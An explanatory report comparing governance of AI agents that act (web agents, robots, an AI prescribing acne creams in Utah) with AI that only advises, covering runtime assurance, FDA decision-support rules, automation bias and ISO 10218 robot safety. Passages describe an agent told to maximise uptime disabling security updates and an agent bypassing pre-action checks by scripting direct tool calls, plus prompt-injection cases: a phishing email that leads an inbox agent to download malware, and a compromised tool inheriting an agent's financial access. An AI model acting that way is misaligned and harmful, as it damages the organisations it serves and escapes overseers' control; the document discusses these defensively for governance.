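# Governance requirements for robots and web agents compared with AI systems that only analyse

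## What changes when an AI system acts instead of answering

Rules for AI systems cover what their makers must test before release, how the systems must be monitored while they run, and who can stop them. When a system only produces information, such as a credit score or a reading of an X-ray, the rules deal mostly with whether that information is accurate and fair. When a system moves a robot arm or submits a payment, its output may take effect before anyone checks it. Engineers have long dealt with this problem in factories, aircraft and cars, which have detailed safety standards. Standards for software that operates a browser or a company's accounts are much newer. Regulators and operators therefore have to decide whether AI that acts should meet stricter requirements than AI that answers, and how much stricter.

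### One model, several kinds of system

An *analytical system* is an AI system that produces information for a person or program to use, such as an answer, score or forecast, but takes no action itself. An *agent* pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions through tools or machinery. A tool is any function outside the model that the model can call, such as a database query or an email client. *Embodied agents* act on the physical world through a robot, vehicle or other machine. *Web agents* operate browsers, websites, accounts or online services.

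The same model can serve as a web agent, an embodied agent or an analytical system. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, along with videos of it working as a web agent on the Texas motor vehicle department's website. The following week, as Williams recounts in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026), an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image. The result was very good after five iterations. In that setup, Astra was an embodied agent. When it answers a question about the bridge's history and a person reads the reply, it is an analytical system. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) is a more systematic test of robot control, a benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid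 through ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises each task five times and then faces new scenes, carrying over only the notes and code it wrote.

The label therefore applies to the whole system, which Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model, H is the "harness" (the software around the model that holds its prompts, tools, memory, credentials and approval steps), E is the environment it works in, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority. An operator can give broad credentials to a weak model or none to a strong one. For the same reason, a system's capability can differ from its autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) treats capability as how well an agent does on benchmarks and autonomy as how far it acts without the user. A rule based only on the model would miss most of these differences,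 which is why governments such as Singapore's grade agents by autonomy and by action-space, the set of actions an agent is able and permitted to take.

The line between answering and acting is also less sharp than the definitions imply. A bank's scoring model only outputs a number. But if other software automatically turns that number into a refusal, no person reviews the decision before it affects the customer, and it makes little difference to the customer that the model itself "carried out no action". Zhu and Cai instead use a scale of delegated authority, from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct changes to the outside world.

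### Nowaczyk's argument

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025), a book chapter from Halmstad University in Sweden, argues that reliability comes mainly from the structure around a model, and sorts agents into families by that structure. Embodied and web agents form one family, which Nowaczyk concludes "demand stricter runtime assurance, sandboxing, and governance than purely analytical agents". The chapter argues from how such systems are engineered and offers no incident counts or experiments, so its conclusion depends on the three reasons it gives: unbounded inputs, long-horizon side-effects and opaque dependencies.

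Nowaczyk uses "unbounded inputs" to mean that a designer cannot list in advance everything a camera will see or every page a browser will open. Sensors are noisy, websites change their layout, and some pages come from people who want the agent to misbehave. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives a simple example. An agent monitors an inbox, an attacker sends a phishing email with commands in its text, and the agent downloads malware. This attack is called *prompt injection*. The attacker plants text in material an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. The same email may well corrupt the output of an analytical system that summarises the inbox, but the result is a bad summary, which somebody still has to act on. Both systems take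 open-ended input, but fewer steps separate the agent's input from harm.

Side-effects that build up over a long task are much closer to being a problem only agents have. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they cause reboots. Each skipped update looks harmless, but the machine gradually becomes easier to break into. Small error rates also compound. If an agent gets each step wrong 0.1% of the time, and errors are independent, a 100-step task has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), and a 1,000-step task has a 63% chance. Zhu and Cai report a related result from τ-bench, a test in which agents handle retail and airline customers. The share of tasks an agent completes on every one of several attempts is well below the share it completes on a single attempt.

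The last issue is opaque dependencies. A robot relies on firmware its operator did not write, and a web agent relies on other people's scripts, cookies and login systems. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical company whose agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up accounts. The company adds a third-party scheduling component, does not review its privileges properly, and checks permissions only once, at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component can then call sensitive account functions through the agent. Because the company has not isolated its agents from each other, the attacker moves on to the ones that handle billing and refunds. Analytical systems also have hidden dependencies. A poisoned data library will spoil a forecast, but it usually cannot take actions such as issuing refunds.

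### Runtime assurance, sandboxing and least privilege

*Runtime assurance* means checking a system while it operates and overriding or stopping it before it breaks a safety limit. Testing before release is not enough for an agent because, as Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), the same agent may take different steps on two runs of the same task, so there is no single behaviour to verify. For machines, Nowaczyk recommends separating fast safety from slow reasoning. Speed limiters and interlocks run in a quick loop close to the hardware and enforce their limits whatever the planner proposes. Nowaczyk's running example is an agent that looks after the batteries of a fleet of electric service vehicles. When an over-temperature alert comes in, the agent forms a hypothesis and simulates the battery. If the predicted risk exceeds a set limit, a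 supervisor component authorises a reversible cut in the vehicle's power and raises a ticket. If any check fails, the agent takes no action on the vehicle and the case goes to a person. Ground-collision avoidance in aircraft works on the same principle and has a mathematical basis.

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment in which a program's actions cannot reach outside systems. Nowaczyk would run a web agent's browser in a container without general network access, with downloads, file system, microphone and camera disabled, and would try actions on a saved copy of the page before the real one. But an agent that books flights eventually has to reach the airline, so the operator must decide what access to outside systems to allow. Good results inside the sandbox are not enough to base that decision on, since a replica website has no real customers and its terms of service never change. Zhu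 and Cai warn against generalising from such replicas to live accounts.

*Least privilege* means giving a program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Nowaczyk's very narrow examples include permission to move at most 0.2 metres at no more than 0.1 metres per second, and permission to fetch pages from listed domains and nothing else. The Australian Signals Directorate describes what happens without least privilege. An organisation lets an agent handle procurement and, to save trouble, grants it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits that access, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because every action ran under the identity of a trusted agent.

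All three are old ideas in safety engineering and computer security. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to handle AI security within their existing frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. On that view, much of the stricter governance of agents consists of applying the rules that a careful company already has for contractors and software with powerful accounts.

### A worked example of expected loss

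Nowaczyk puts no numbers on any of this. A back-of-envelope model helps to see when the conclusion holds:

expected daily loss = outputs × error rate × share of errors not caught × loss per error

The figures below are invented, and the loss can be in any currency.

| Case | Outputs a day | Error rate | Errors not caught | Loss per error | Expected daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical system, careful readers | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 100 | 100 |
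| Agent, nothing checks it | 10,000 | 0.1% | 100% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Agent, monitor catches 90% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Analytical system, readers catch nothing | 1,000 | 1% | 100% | 100 | 1,000 |

The agent in this example is ten times as accurate as the analytical system but loses ten times as much. Both make ten errors a day because the agent's higher volume cancels out its greater accuracy. The difference in losses comes entirely from the lack of a check on the agent's actions. At 1,000 actions a day, the unchecked agent would lose only 100, the same as the analytical system with its careful readers. At its current volume, it would have to err only once in 10,000 actions to reduce its losses to 100 without a monitor.

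Someone has to read an AI system's answer to use it and can catch mistakes in the process, but an agent can act without anyone reviewing what it does. If an agent took 10,000 actions a day, reviewing each one for 30 seconds would take 83 hours, so approving them all would require more than ten full-time reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve every step of a long chain, and recommends placing human decisions at set points according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action.

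In the formula, reversibility affects the loss per error, which the table holds at 100. Suppose the operator can undo half of the unchecked agent's errors at a cost of 10 each. The average loss per error drops to 55 and the daily total to 550. Suppose instead that one uncaught error in a thousand costs 1,000,000. With ten uncaught errors a day, that happens about once in a hundred days, and the expected loss rises from 1,000 a day to about 11,000. On almost all of those days the operator would see nothing wrong. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as depending on what the tool does and what a rollback costs in practice, whoever authorised the action, so an approval step does not make an action any safer to undo. This is why the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, advises having a person approve actions "where the cost of error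 is high", such as system resets and the deletion of critical records.

Physical injury is the obvious irreversible loss. Neely (2026), in the opinion piece *AI Governance Must Leave the Screen and Enter the Physical World*, warns that a machine's misjudged action "can injure rather than merely mislead". This slightly overstates the contrast, since a misled doctor can also injure someone, though the doctor has a chance to notice the error first.

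The third row of the table may also overstate the monitor's value, because it counts the nine errors caught each day but not the monitor's own mistakes. If the monitor also stops 1% of the agent's 9,990 correct actions, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in twelve is real. People get used to false alarms and start clicking "approve" out of habit. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that an agent whose human approvals are a formality has more autonomy in practice than its configuration shows. Its remedy is to measure how long reviewers take, how often they reject or edit a proposal, and whether they notice faulty proposals that testers insert and block before they take effect.

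The same doubt applies to people who read answers, which weakens the case for treating agents more strictly. In the last row, the readers catch nothing, and the analytical system loses exactly as much as the unchecked agent. Evidence that people over-trust advice is easy to find, especially in medicine. Some proposed risk scores assume that readers are diligent. *Recursive Governance* (2026), for instance, rates an agent's impact at 5 if it gives recommendations to a person with authority to decide, and at 10 if it writes directly to a trading or credit system without confirmation. That difference is fair only if the person really decides. If an organisation's staff accept every recommendation, it is probably sensible to regulate the system as though it acted.

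### Why rules have to cover sequences of actions

If the danger comes from an agent's actions, one option is to regulate those actions directly. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes leaving the agent's planning alone and placing a gate at the point where it would cause an irreversible side-effect. The action goes ahead only if separate outside authorities have each attested that one of its preconditions holds. An advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require inspecting the agent's reasoning, which is hard to do, and it would treat careless and careful agents alike.

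The expected-loss formula and a simple gate both assume that each error belongs to a single action, but Kaptein and colleagues argue that many of the violations organisations worry about involve several actions. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a customer database and to email people outside the company, but doing one after the other may leak data. They note that inspecting either step alone would not reveal the leak. In their harder case, two agents at a financial firm are on opposite sides of an information barrier between advisory work and trading. The advisory agent looks at a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent. If the answer contains related information, the advisory agent now holds material from both sides, although neither agent has broken its own rules.

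Their remedy is to write each policy as a function π(A, P, s\*, Σ), where A is the agent's identity, P is the path of steps it has taken, s\* is the action it proposes next, and Σ is a record shared across all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability, from 0 to 1, that the action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that depends on the agent's identity and the type of action but ignores P and Σ. Instructions in a prompt don't fit this definition of a policy, because they make bad paths less likely but cannot block them.

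A control program combines the policies' scores as v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)… and compares the result with what the organisation will tolerate. Suppose a company grades its data from 0 to 5, and an agent that has read a level-4 file proposes an outside email. The data-leak policy returns 4/5, or 0.8. A second policy, on how many steps the agent has taken, returns 0.1. The combined score is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82, and the program might block the email or ask for a person's approval. The formula gives a true probability only if the violations are independent, and the 4/5 here is a sensitivity grade rather than a probability. Kaptein and colleagues list the calibration of such risks among their open problems, and they present a framework without experimental results. The point about sequences doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because even a plain rule that forbids outside email after a confidential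 read requires a record of what the agent has done.

The organisation aims to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping expected violations under a fixed budget. This aim also guards against excess caution, because a control program that blocked every task would prevent all violations but produce no work.

A check must run before the action to prevent a violation, because reading the logs afterwards can only reveal one that has already happened. The monitor in the worked example achieves its 90% only if it runs beforehand, or if the operator can undo what it finds. Checking beforehand requires control of the environment the agent runs in, and a company that rents an agent from an outside supplier may receive logs but have no way to intercept actions. Even with that control, an agent that can write and run code could bypass the check by writing a script that calls a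 tool directly. Kaptein and colleagues leave that problem open.

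## Medical software that advises and medical software that prescribes

Medical software that advises and medical software that prescribes do much the same job. Some programs suggest a treatment to a doctor, and since October 2026 one company's program in Utah has also written prescriptions. US law had settled well before then which medical software needs a regulator's attention, and the test is not whether the software advises or acts.

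### When advice counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and some devices need its permission before they go on sale. Software can be a device. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act took several kinds of software out of that category, including some *clinical decision support*, meaning programs that help a clinician choose a test, diagnosis or treatment. The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a briefing by two FDA officials, list four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

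1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

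FDA guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is not binding but shows how the agency reads the statute. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device. Photographs of skin count as medical images if they were taken for a medical purpose or the software analyses them for one. A ranked list of treatments for a doctor to consider is a recommendation in the statute's sense, but a single directive is not. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers is a device because they are not health care professionals.

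Independent review matters most for comparing advice with action because it concerns whether the doctor really decides. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what inputs it needs, how they built and validated the algorithm, and on what data. The output should also show the doctor what is unknown about the patient, such as a missing or corrupted value. A program that lists treatment options for kidney failure can meet these terms, but a sepsis alarm cannot, however good its documentation, because the doctor has no time to read it. The guidance makes the same distinction for programs that predict heart attacks and similar events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts general future risk, but does intend to oversee one that predicts an event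 in the next 24 hours.

The agency's reason is *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems. A doctor may follow bad advice, or may fail to act because no alert appeared. Both errors are more likely when the doctor is in a hurry.

The FDA issued the current guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing the September 2022 version, and reissued it on 29 January. As Faruq and Deoras explain, the agency no longer considers time pressure when deciding whether an output is a recommendation, but still considers it when assessing independent review. A program that names one specific treatment still fails the third criterion, but the FDA now will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. A program may therefore recommend a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays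 and past antibiotic use. This enforcement policy does not apply if the program also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection.

*5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, concludes that the FDA kept many of its existing policies and did not fundamentally deregulate. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, describes the updates as incremental. These assessments seem fair for the criteria as a whole. But a doctor who sees one recommended drug has less to weigh up than a doctor who sees five, so the concession on single recommendations makes the exemption depend more heavily on doctors' willingness to disagree with the software.

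None of the four criteria concerns whether the software acts. A program that only analyses near-infrared images for bleeding in the brain is still a device. Exemption depends mostly on whether a qualified person has the time and information to reject the software's advice. A program that prescribed with no doctor involved would fail on that ground, but so would a lot of software that only gives answers.

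### Nolla's acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Adults in Utah download an app, verify their identity, give consent, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The company says they then receive a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes, with a prescription if appropriate (ABC News, *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah*, 2026).

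The system can prescribe only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can select only from treatment pathways approved in advance. The company's chief medical advisor explains in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that its clinicians take the case if a patient needs anything else, such as an oral drug.

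Oversight loosens in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approve every prescription before it reaches the patient |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Review every case after the AI has issued the prescription |
| 3 | The rest of the pilot | Review a sample of prescriptions afterwards |

Reports differ on how often the later reviews happen. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. The company says reviews happen at least weekly in the second stage and cover a 10% sample each month in the third, plus every case that involves a side effect or an escalation to a clinician. It also says that the first stage lasts at least four weeks, with two physicians independently approving each prescription, and that the second lasts at least eight weeks. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement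 between the system and physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

These conditions are sensible, but small numbers limit what they can establish. If 100 patients in a row have no serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 500 patients, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Reviewing only a sample of prescriptions can also miss faults. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month, ten of them share a fault, and a physician reads a random 10%, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the sample contains none of the ten.

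This may well be good enough for acne creams. From the second stage on, physicians review prescriptions that have already gone out, but a patient can usually stop using a cream that irritates their skin. The same three stages would be much harder to defend for a drug whose first dose could cause lasting injury. The company's medical advisor told KSL that the approach also shows promise for urinary tract infections and influenza, and that the company is exploring birth control.

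Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine, but the pilot relies on an exception. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain state rules for twelve months, and only for the services in the company's proposal. It states that the exception is not an endorsement and forbids the company to use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, so someone remains answerable for a bad prescription even though no doctor wrote it. The same liability term would be just as useful for software that only gives advice.

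Doctors objected more strongly to an earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic handles prescription refills. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers that letter. The state involved board members in designing Nolla's pilot. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argued against rushing into AI refills. It accepts that refilling a stable, long-term prescription is less risky than diagnosing disease, but objects that a machine would receive an authority that people earn through years of education, supervised training, examinations and a licence. This is a reason to treat prescribing more strictly than advising even if the two are equally accurate, though it leaves open what a machine's equivalent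 of a licence should be. Nolla's staged approval resembles supervised training in some ways, but leads to a much narrower scope of practice.

The state could not waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA had permitted its marketing before the pilot began. Under the FDA's guidance, it looks like a device, because it analyses photographs of skin for a medical purpose and gives its results to patients. This does not by itself mean that the company needed clearance, because the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk device software. But the app would still analyse photographs and give patients the results if it only told them which cream to ask their doctor for. Prescribing therefore changed the system's position under Utah's licensing law but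 did not change the federal question.

### The objection that advice acts through people

A wrong dose does the same damage whether software sends it to the pharmacy or a doctor copies it from a screen. If consequences are what matter, regulators should grade systems by how much harm their errors cause and how often those errors reach people, rather than by who performs the last step. EU law already does something similar when it treats loan scoring as high-risk, even though the software only produces a score.

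The usual reply is that people can refuse advice. Researchers can test this by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

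| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are huge, even though the radiologists had the images in front of them. But they compare wrong suggestions with correct ones, so they do not show how much worse wrong advice is than no advice. Some of the radiologists might have misjudged the same images unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did compare accuracy with a baseline. Wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct advice made the professionals much more likely to decide well. So advice can mislead people who would otherwise have been right, but an adviser may still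 be worth having if it is right often enough.

Neither experiment measures what happens in a hospital. The radiologists received wrong suggestions in 30% of the later cases, and no patient depended on their answers. Research on language models is getting closer to ordinary practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, gave doctors spoken AI support while they questioned a simulated patient, and also found a sign of over-reliance.

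Other randomised trials test whether doctors can learn to resist bad advice from AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares physicians who receive erroneous recommendations with those who receive error-free ones. All have had training in AI and are free to ignore the model, so the trial directly tests whether these safeguards protect against its errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a nudge, a small change in how a choice is presented, in a randomised trial of 72 AI-trained physicians assessing six written cases. The aim is for doctors to match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice, since a doctor who distrusted everything would lose the benefit of good recommendations.

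The best evidence on the other side comes from a trial in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* randomised consultations to go ahead with or without help from a chatbot called PreA, then compared the doctors' notes. A classifier distinguished the groups' notes little better than chance (an F1 score of 0.57, where 1 is perfect; P = 0.81), and the notes did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The paper calls this "compelling evidence" against doctors simply adopting what the model wrote. The result does count against wholesale copying, but it is better evidence that doctors keep their own habits than that they catch mistakes. The trial did not plant errors, and if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have done anyway, their notes would look alike whether or not they had thought carefully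 about its suggestions.

Outside medicine, the person who receives the advice may have no training to judge it, and may be a child. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets users talk to invented characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into a harmful dependence. The company argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the case proceed. Although the app could only converse, the remaining claims included some that it was a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

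Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Moffatt could have checked this advice, and the airline pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia still ordered the airline to pay him compensation, reasoning that customers should not have to check one part of a company's website against another.

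### How much protection a reader gives

The mammogram figures suggest that a doctor's ability to reject the software's advice gives some protection, but not much. When the software's suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists still rated a fifth of the images correctly, and the most experienced nearly half. No group came close to the 90% of errors that careful readers caught in the earlier expected-loss calculation. A regulator who exempts software because a doctor reads its output should probably ask for evidence of how often doctors overrule it when it is wrong.

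The FDA's main safeguard is explaining the software's output to users, but the evidence on whether this works is discouraging. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that giving reasons for an AI system's output does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes makes people trust wrong recommendations more. People also defer more when an output is difficult to check. A developer could therefore supply everything the guidance recommends and still have users who rely primarily on the software. The guidance mentions usability testing in some cases, and a test with planted errors would come closer to measuring that reliance, which the statute addresses.

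The same weakness affects the human checks on systems that act. In the first stage of Nolla's pilot, physicians review a prescription that the AI has already written, so they are in much the same position as the radiologists. Their approvals also count towards the 95% agreement that the company needs before the AI can prescribe first and have its prescriptions reviewed later. If automation bias inflates that figure, the system could gain autonomy because reviewers were not checking it closely. Having two physicians review each case independently helps less than it appears to, because both see the same suggestion. A fairer test would have each physician choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, for at least some of the first 100 patients.

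## Industrial robots: ISO 10218 and the separate safety system

A robot arm that moves at a metre per second is too fast for a person to review each movement, so factories use a second control system that slows or stops the robot when someone comes too close, regardless of its program. The main international standard is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) last revised in February 2025. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), is for companies that make robots. Part 2, whose British edition is BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), is for *integrators*, the companies that combine a robot with a gripper, a program and guards and install it in a factory.

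ISO treats a robot on its own as "partly completed machinery" because it has no tool or task. Both parts of ISO 10218 assume a workplace that bars or restricts public access and whose operators are working adults. The standard does not cover household robots, medical robots or robots that serve the public.

### From hazards to safety functions

The integrator begins with a risk assessment under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery. The integrator lists the hazards in each task, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides which risks to reduce. The 2011 edition of Part 2 listed ten tasks to consider, and the 2025 edition lists 22, including software integration, changes to the application and disposal. The risk depends only partly on the choice of robot. BSI's edition contrasts a small but harmful load, a hot metal bolt, with a large but harmless one, a box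 of paper tissues.

Engineers then reduce the risks in a fixed order of preference. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and safety that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives the order as follows:

1. Make the design itself safe, for example with rounded edges or a weaker motor.
2. Add guards and protective devices, such as a fence or a scanner that stops the robot.
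3. Give users information about the risks that remain.

A motor too weak to crush anyone remains safe even if the scanner fails, while a warning helps only people who read and act on it. Under this ordering, the explanations that the FDA expects from exempt medical software would be the last resort.

A *safety function* is a part of a machine's control system meant to prevent injury, and it belongs to the second step. Examples in ISO 10218 include the emergency stop, the protective stop (which a sensor can trigger), speed monitoring, and a monitored standstill, in which the system checks that the robot stays still while someone works beside it. Each one brings the machine to a safe state or keeps it there. For an arm on a fixed base, the safe state is usually standing still, but a robot that must balance would fall over if it stopped moving.

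In the last stage, validation, the manufacturer and the integrator check that the finished design meets the requirements. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 clause by clause and reports that Part 1's table of verification methods grew from 8 pages to nearly 19. The manufacturer must measure a robot's stopping time and distance at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and extension, unless the robot has a function that limits either one. If the design allows the robot to touch people, the integrator must measure the force and pressure of the contact.

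### The 2025 revision

The 2011 edition already required reliable safety functions, but the new one specifies more precisely how reliable each must be, as the title of Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* indicates. Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. Class I covers robots whose moving arm weighs no more than 10 kg, exerts no more than 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 mm per second. Their safety functions need only meet performance level b, while those of all other robots must meet the much stricter level d. Both classes act on the physical world, so their requirements differ only because of how much harm each could do. Regulators of AI agents could reasonably copy this approach.

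The 2011 edition did not mention cybersecurity. Manufacturers and integrators must now assess cyber threats and protect the control system against unauthorised access. The software that holds the safety settings, such as a speed limit, must also generate a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the settings. This protection is more important when an AI model plans the robot's work over the same network. If the model could log in and raise the speed limit, the safety system would no longer be separate in practice. *Converging Safety and Security* (2026) describes a draft European standard, prEN 50742, that deals with this kind of corruption and supports the EU Machinery Regulation.

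The revision also changed the status of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO states only that most of its requirements were added to Part 2, although Hartmann and colleagues describe it as "fully absorbed". The method for calculating a safe distance is in a binding annex, but the limits on force and pressure for 29 regions of the body are in an informative annex, so they are still guidance.

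ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application can be safe to work beside. An arm gentle enough to bump into someone harmlessly could still injure them if it were holding a knife.

### Performance levels and failure rates

ISO 13849 grades safety functions in machinery from a to e by how often they fail dangerously. It is simpler than IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, but also covers hydraulic and pneumatic controls. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SILs) instead of letters. Machine builders who prefer SILs can follow the machinery standard IEC 62061, and ISO 10218 accepts either ISO 13849 or IEC 62061.

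| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Approximate SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | None |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 1 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 2 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3 |

A dangerous failure means that the safety function would not work if someone needed it. It causes an injury only if a person is in the robot's way before anyone finds the fault. At level d, a company that runs 1,000 robots for 6,000 hours a year each should expect between 0.6 and 6 dangerous failures a year in any one safety function across the fleet, and far fewer injuries.

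Engineers calculate these rates from the reliability of the parts and the way they connect. A single channel with a mean time of 100 years to a dangerous failure has a rate of 1/(100 × 8,760), or about 1.14 in a million per hour. This is slightly too high for level d, even though the parts are very reliable. Designers therefore add equipment that tests the channel regularly, or a second channel that can stop the robot if the first fails. A second channel helps much less if one cause, such as a power surge, can disable both, so ISO 13849 also requires measures against common causes.

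The failure rate mostly reflects random hardware failures. If an engineer draws the protected zone in the wrong place, the function will fail every time someone enters from the side left uncovered, however reliable its parts are. Functional safety standards address these *systematic failures* by controlling how engineers specify, write and test the system.

### The separation distance

In *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors measure how far a person is from the robot, and the robot must be able to stop before they meet. The formula from ISO/TS 15066 is now in Part 2 of ISO 10218. With its safety margins combined into one term, it is:

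S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + M

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and S_s is the distance it covers while stopping. M is the distance a person can reach into the sensed area before detection, plus the errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

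Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that moves at 1.0 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then stops in 0.3 seconds over a distance of 0.15 m. With margins of 0.30 m, the required distance is:

1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 1.19 m

The person's walking accounts for more than half of this distance. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that ISO 13855 sets the speed at 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand.

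A slower robot needs less space to stop. If the brakes slow it at a constant rate, its stopping time is proportional to its speed and its stopping distance is proportional to the square of its speed. The distances below are in centimetres.

| Robot speed | Person walks | Robot moves before braking | Robot moves while braking | Margins | Required distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 64 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 119 |
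| 0.5 m/s | 40 | 5 | 3.8 | 30 | 78.8 |
| 0.25 m/s | 28 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 30 | 61.4 |

Halving the robot's speed cuts the required distance by about a third, mostly because the person has less time to walk before the robot stops.

In practice, the controller often needs the answer the other way round: given how far away the person is, how fast may the robot move? *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) rearranges the formula to give the highest safe speed:

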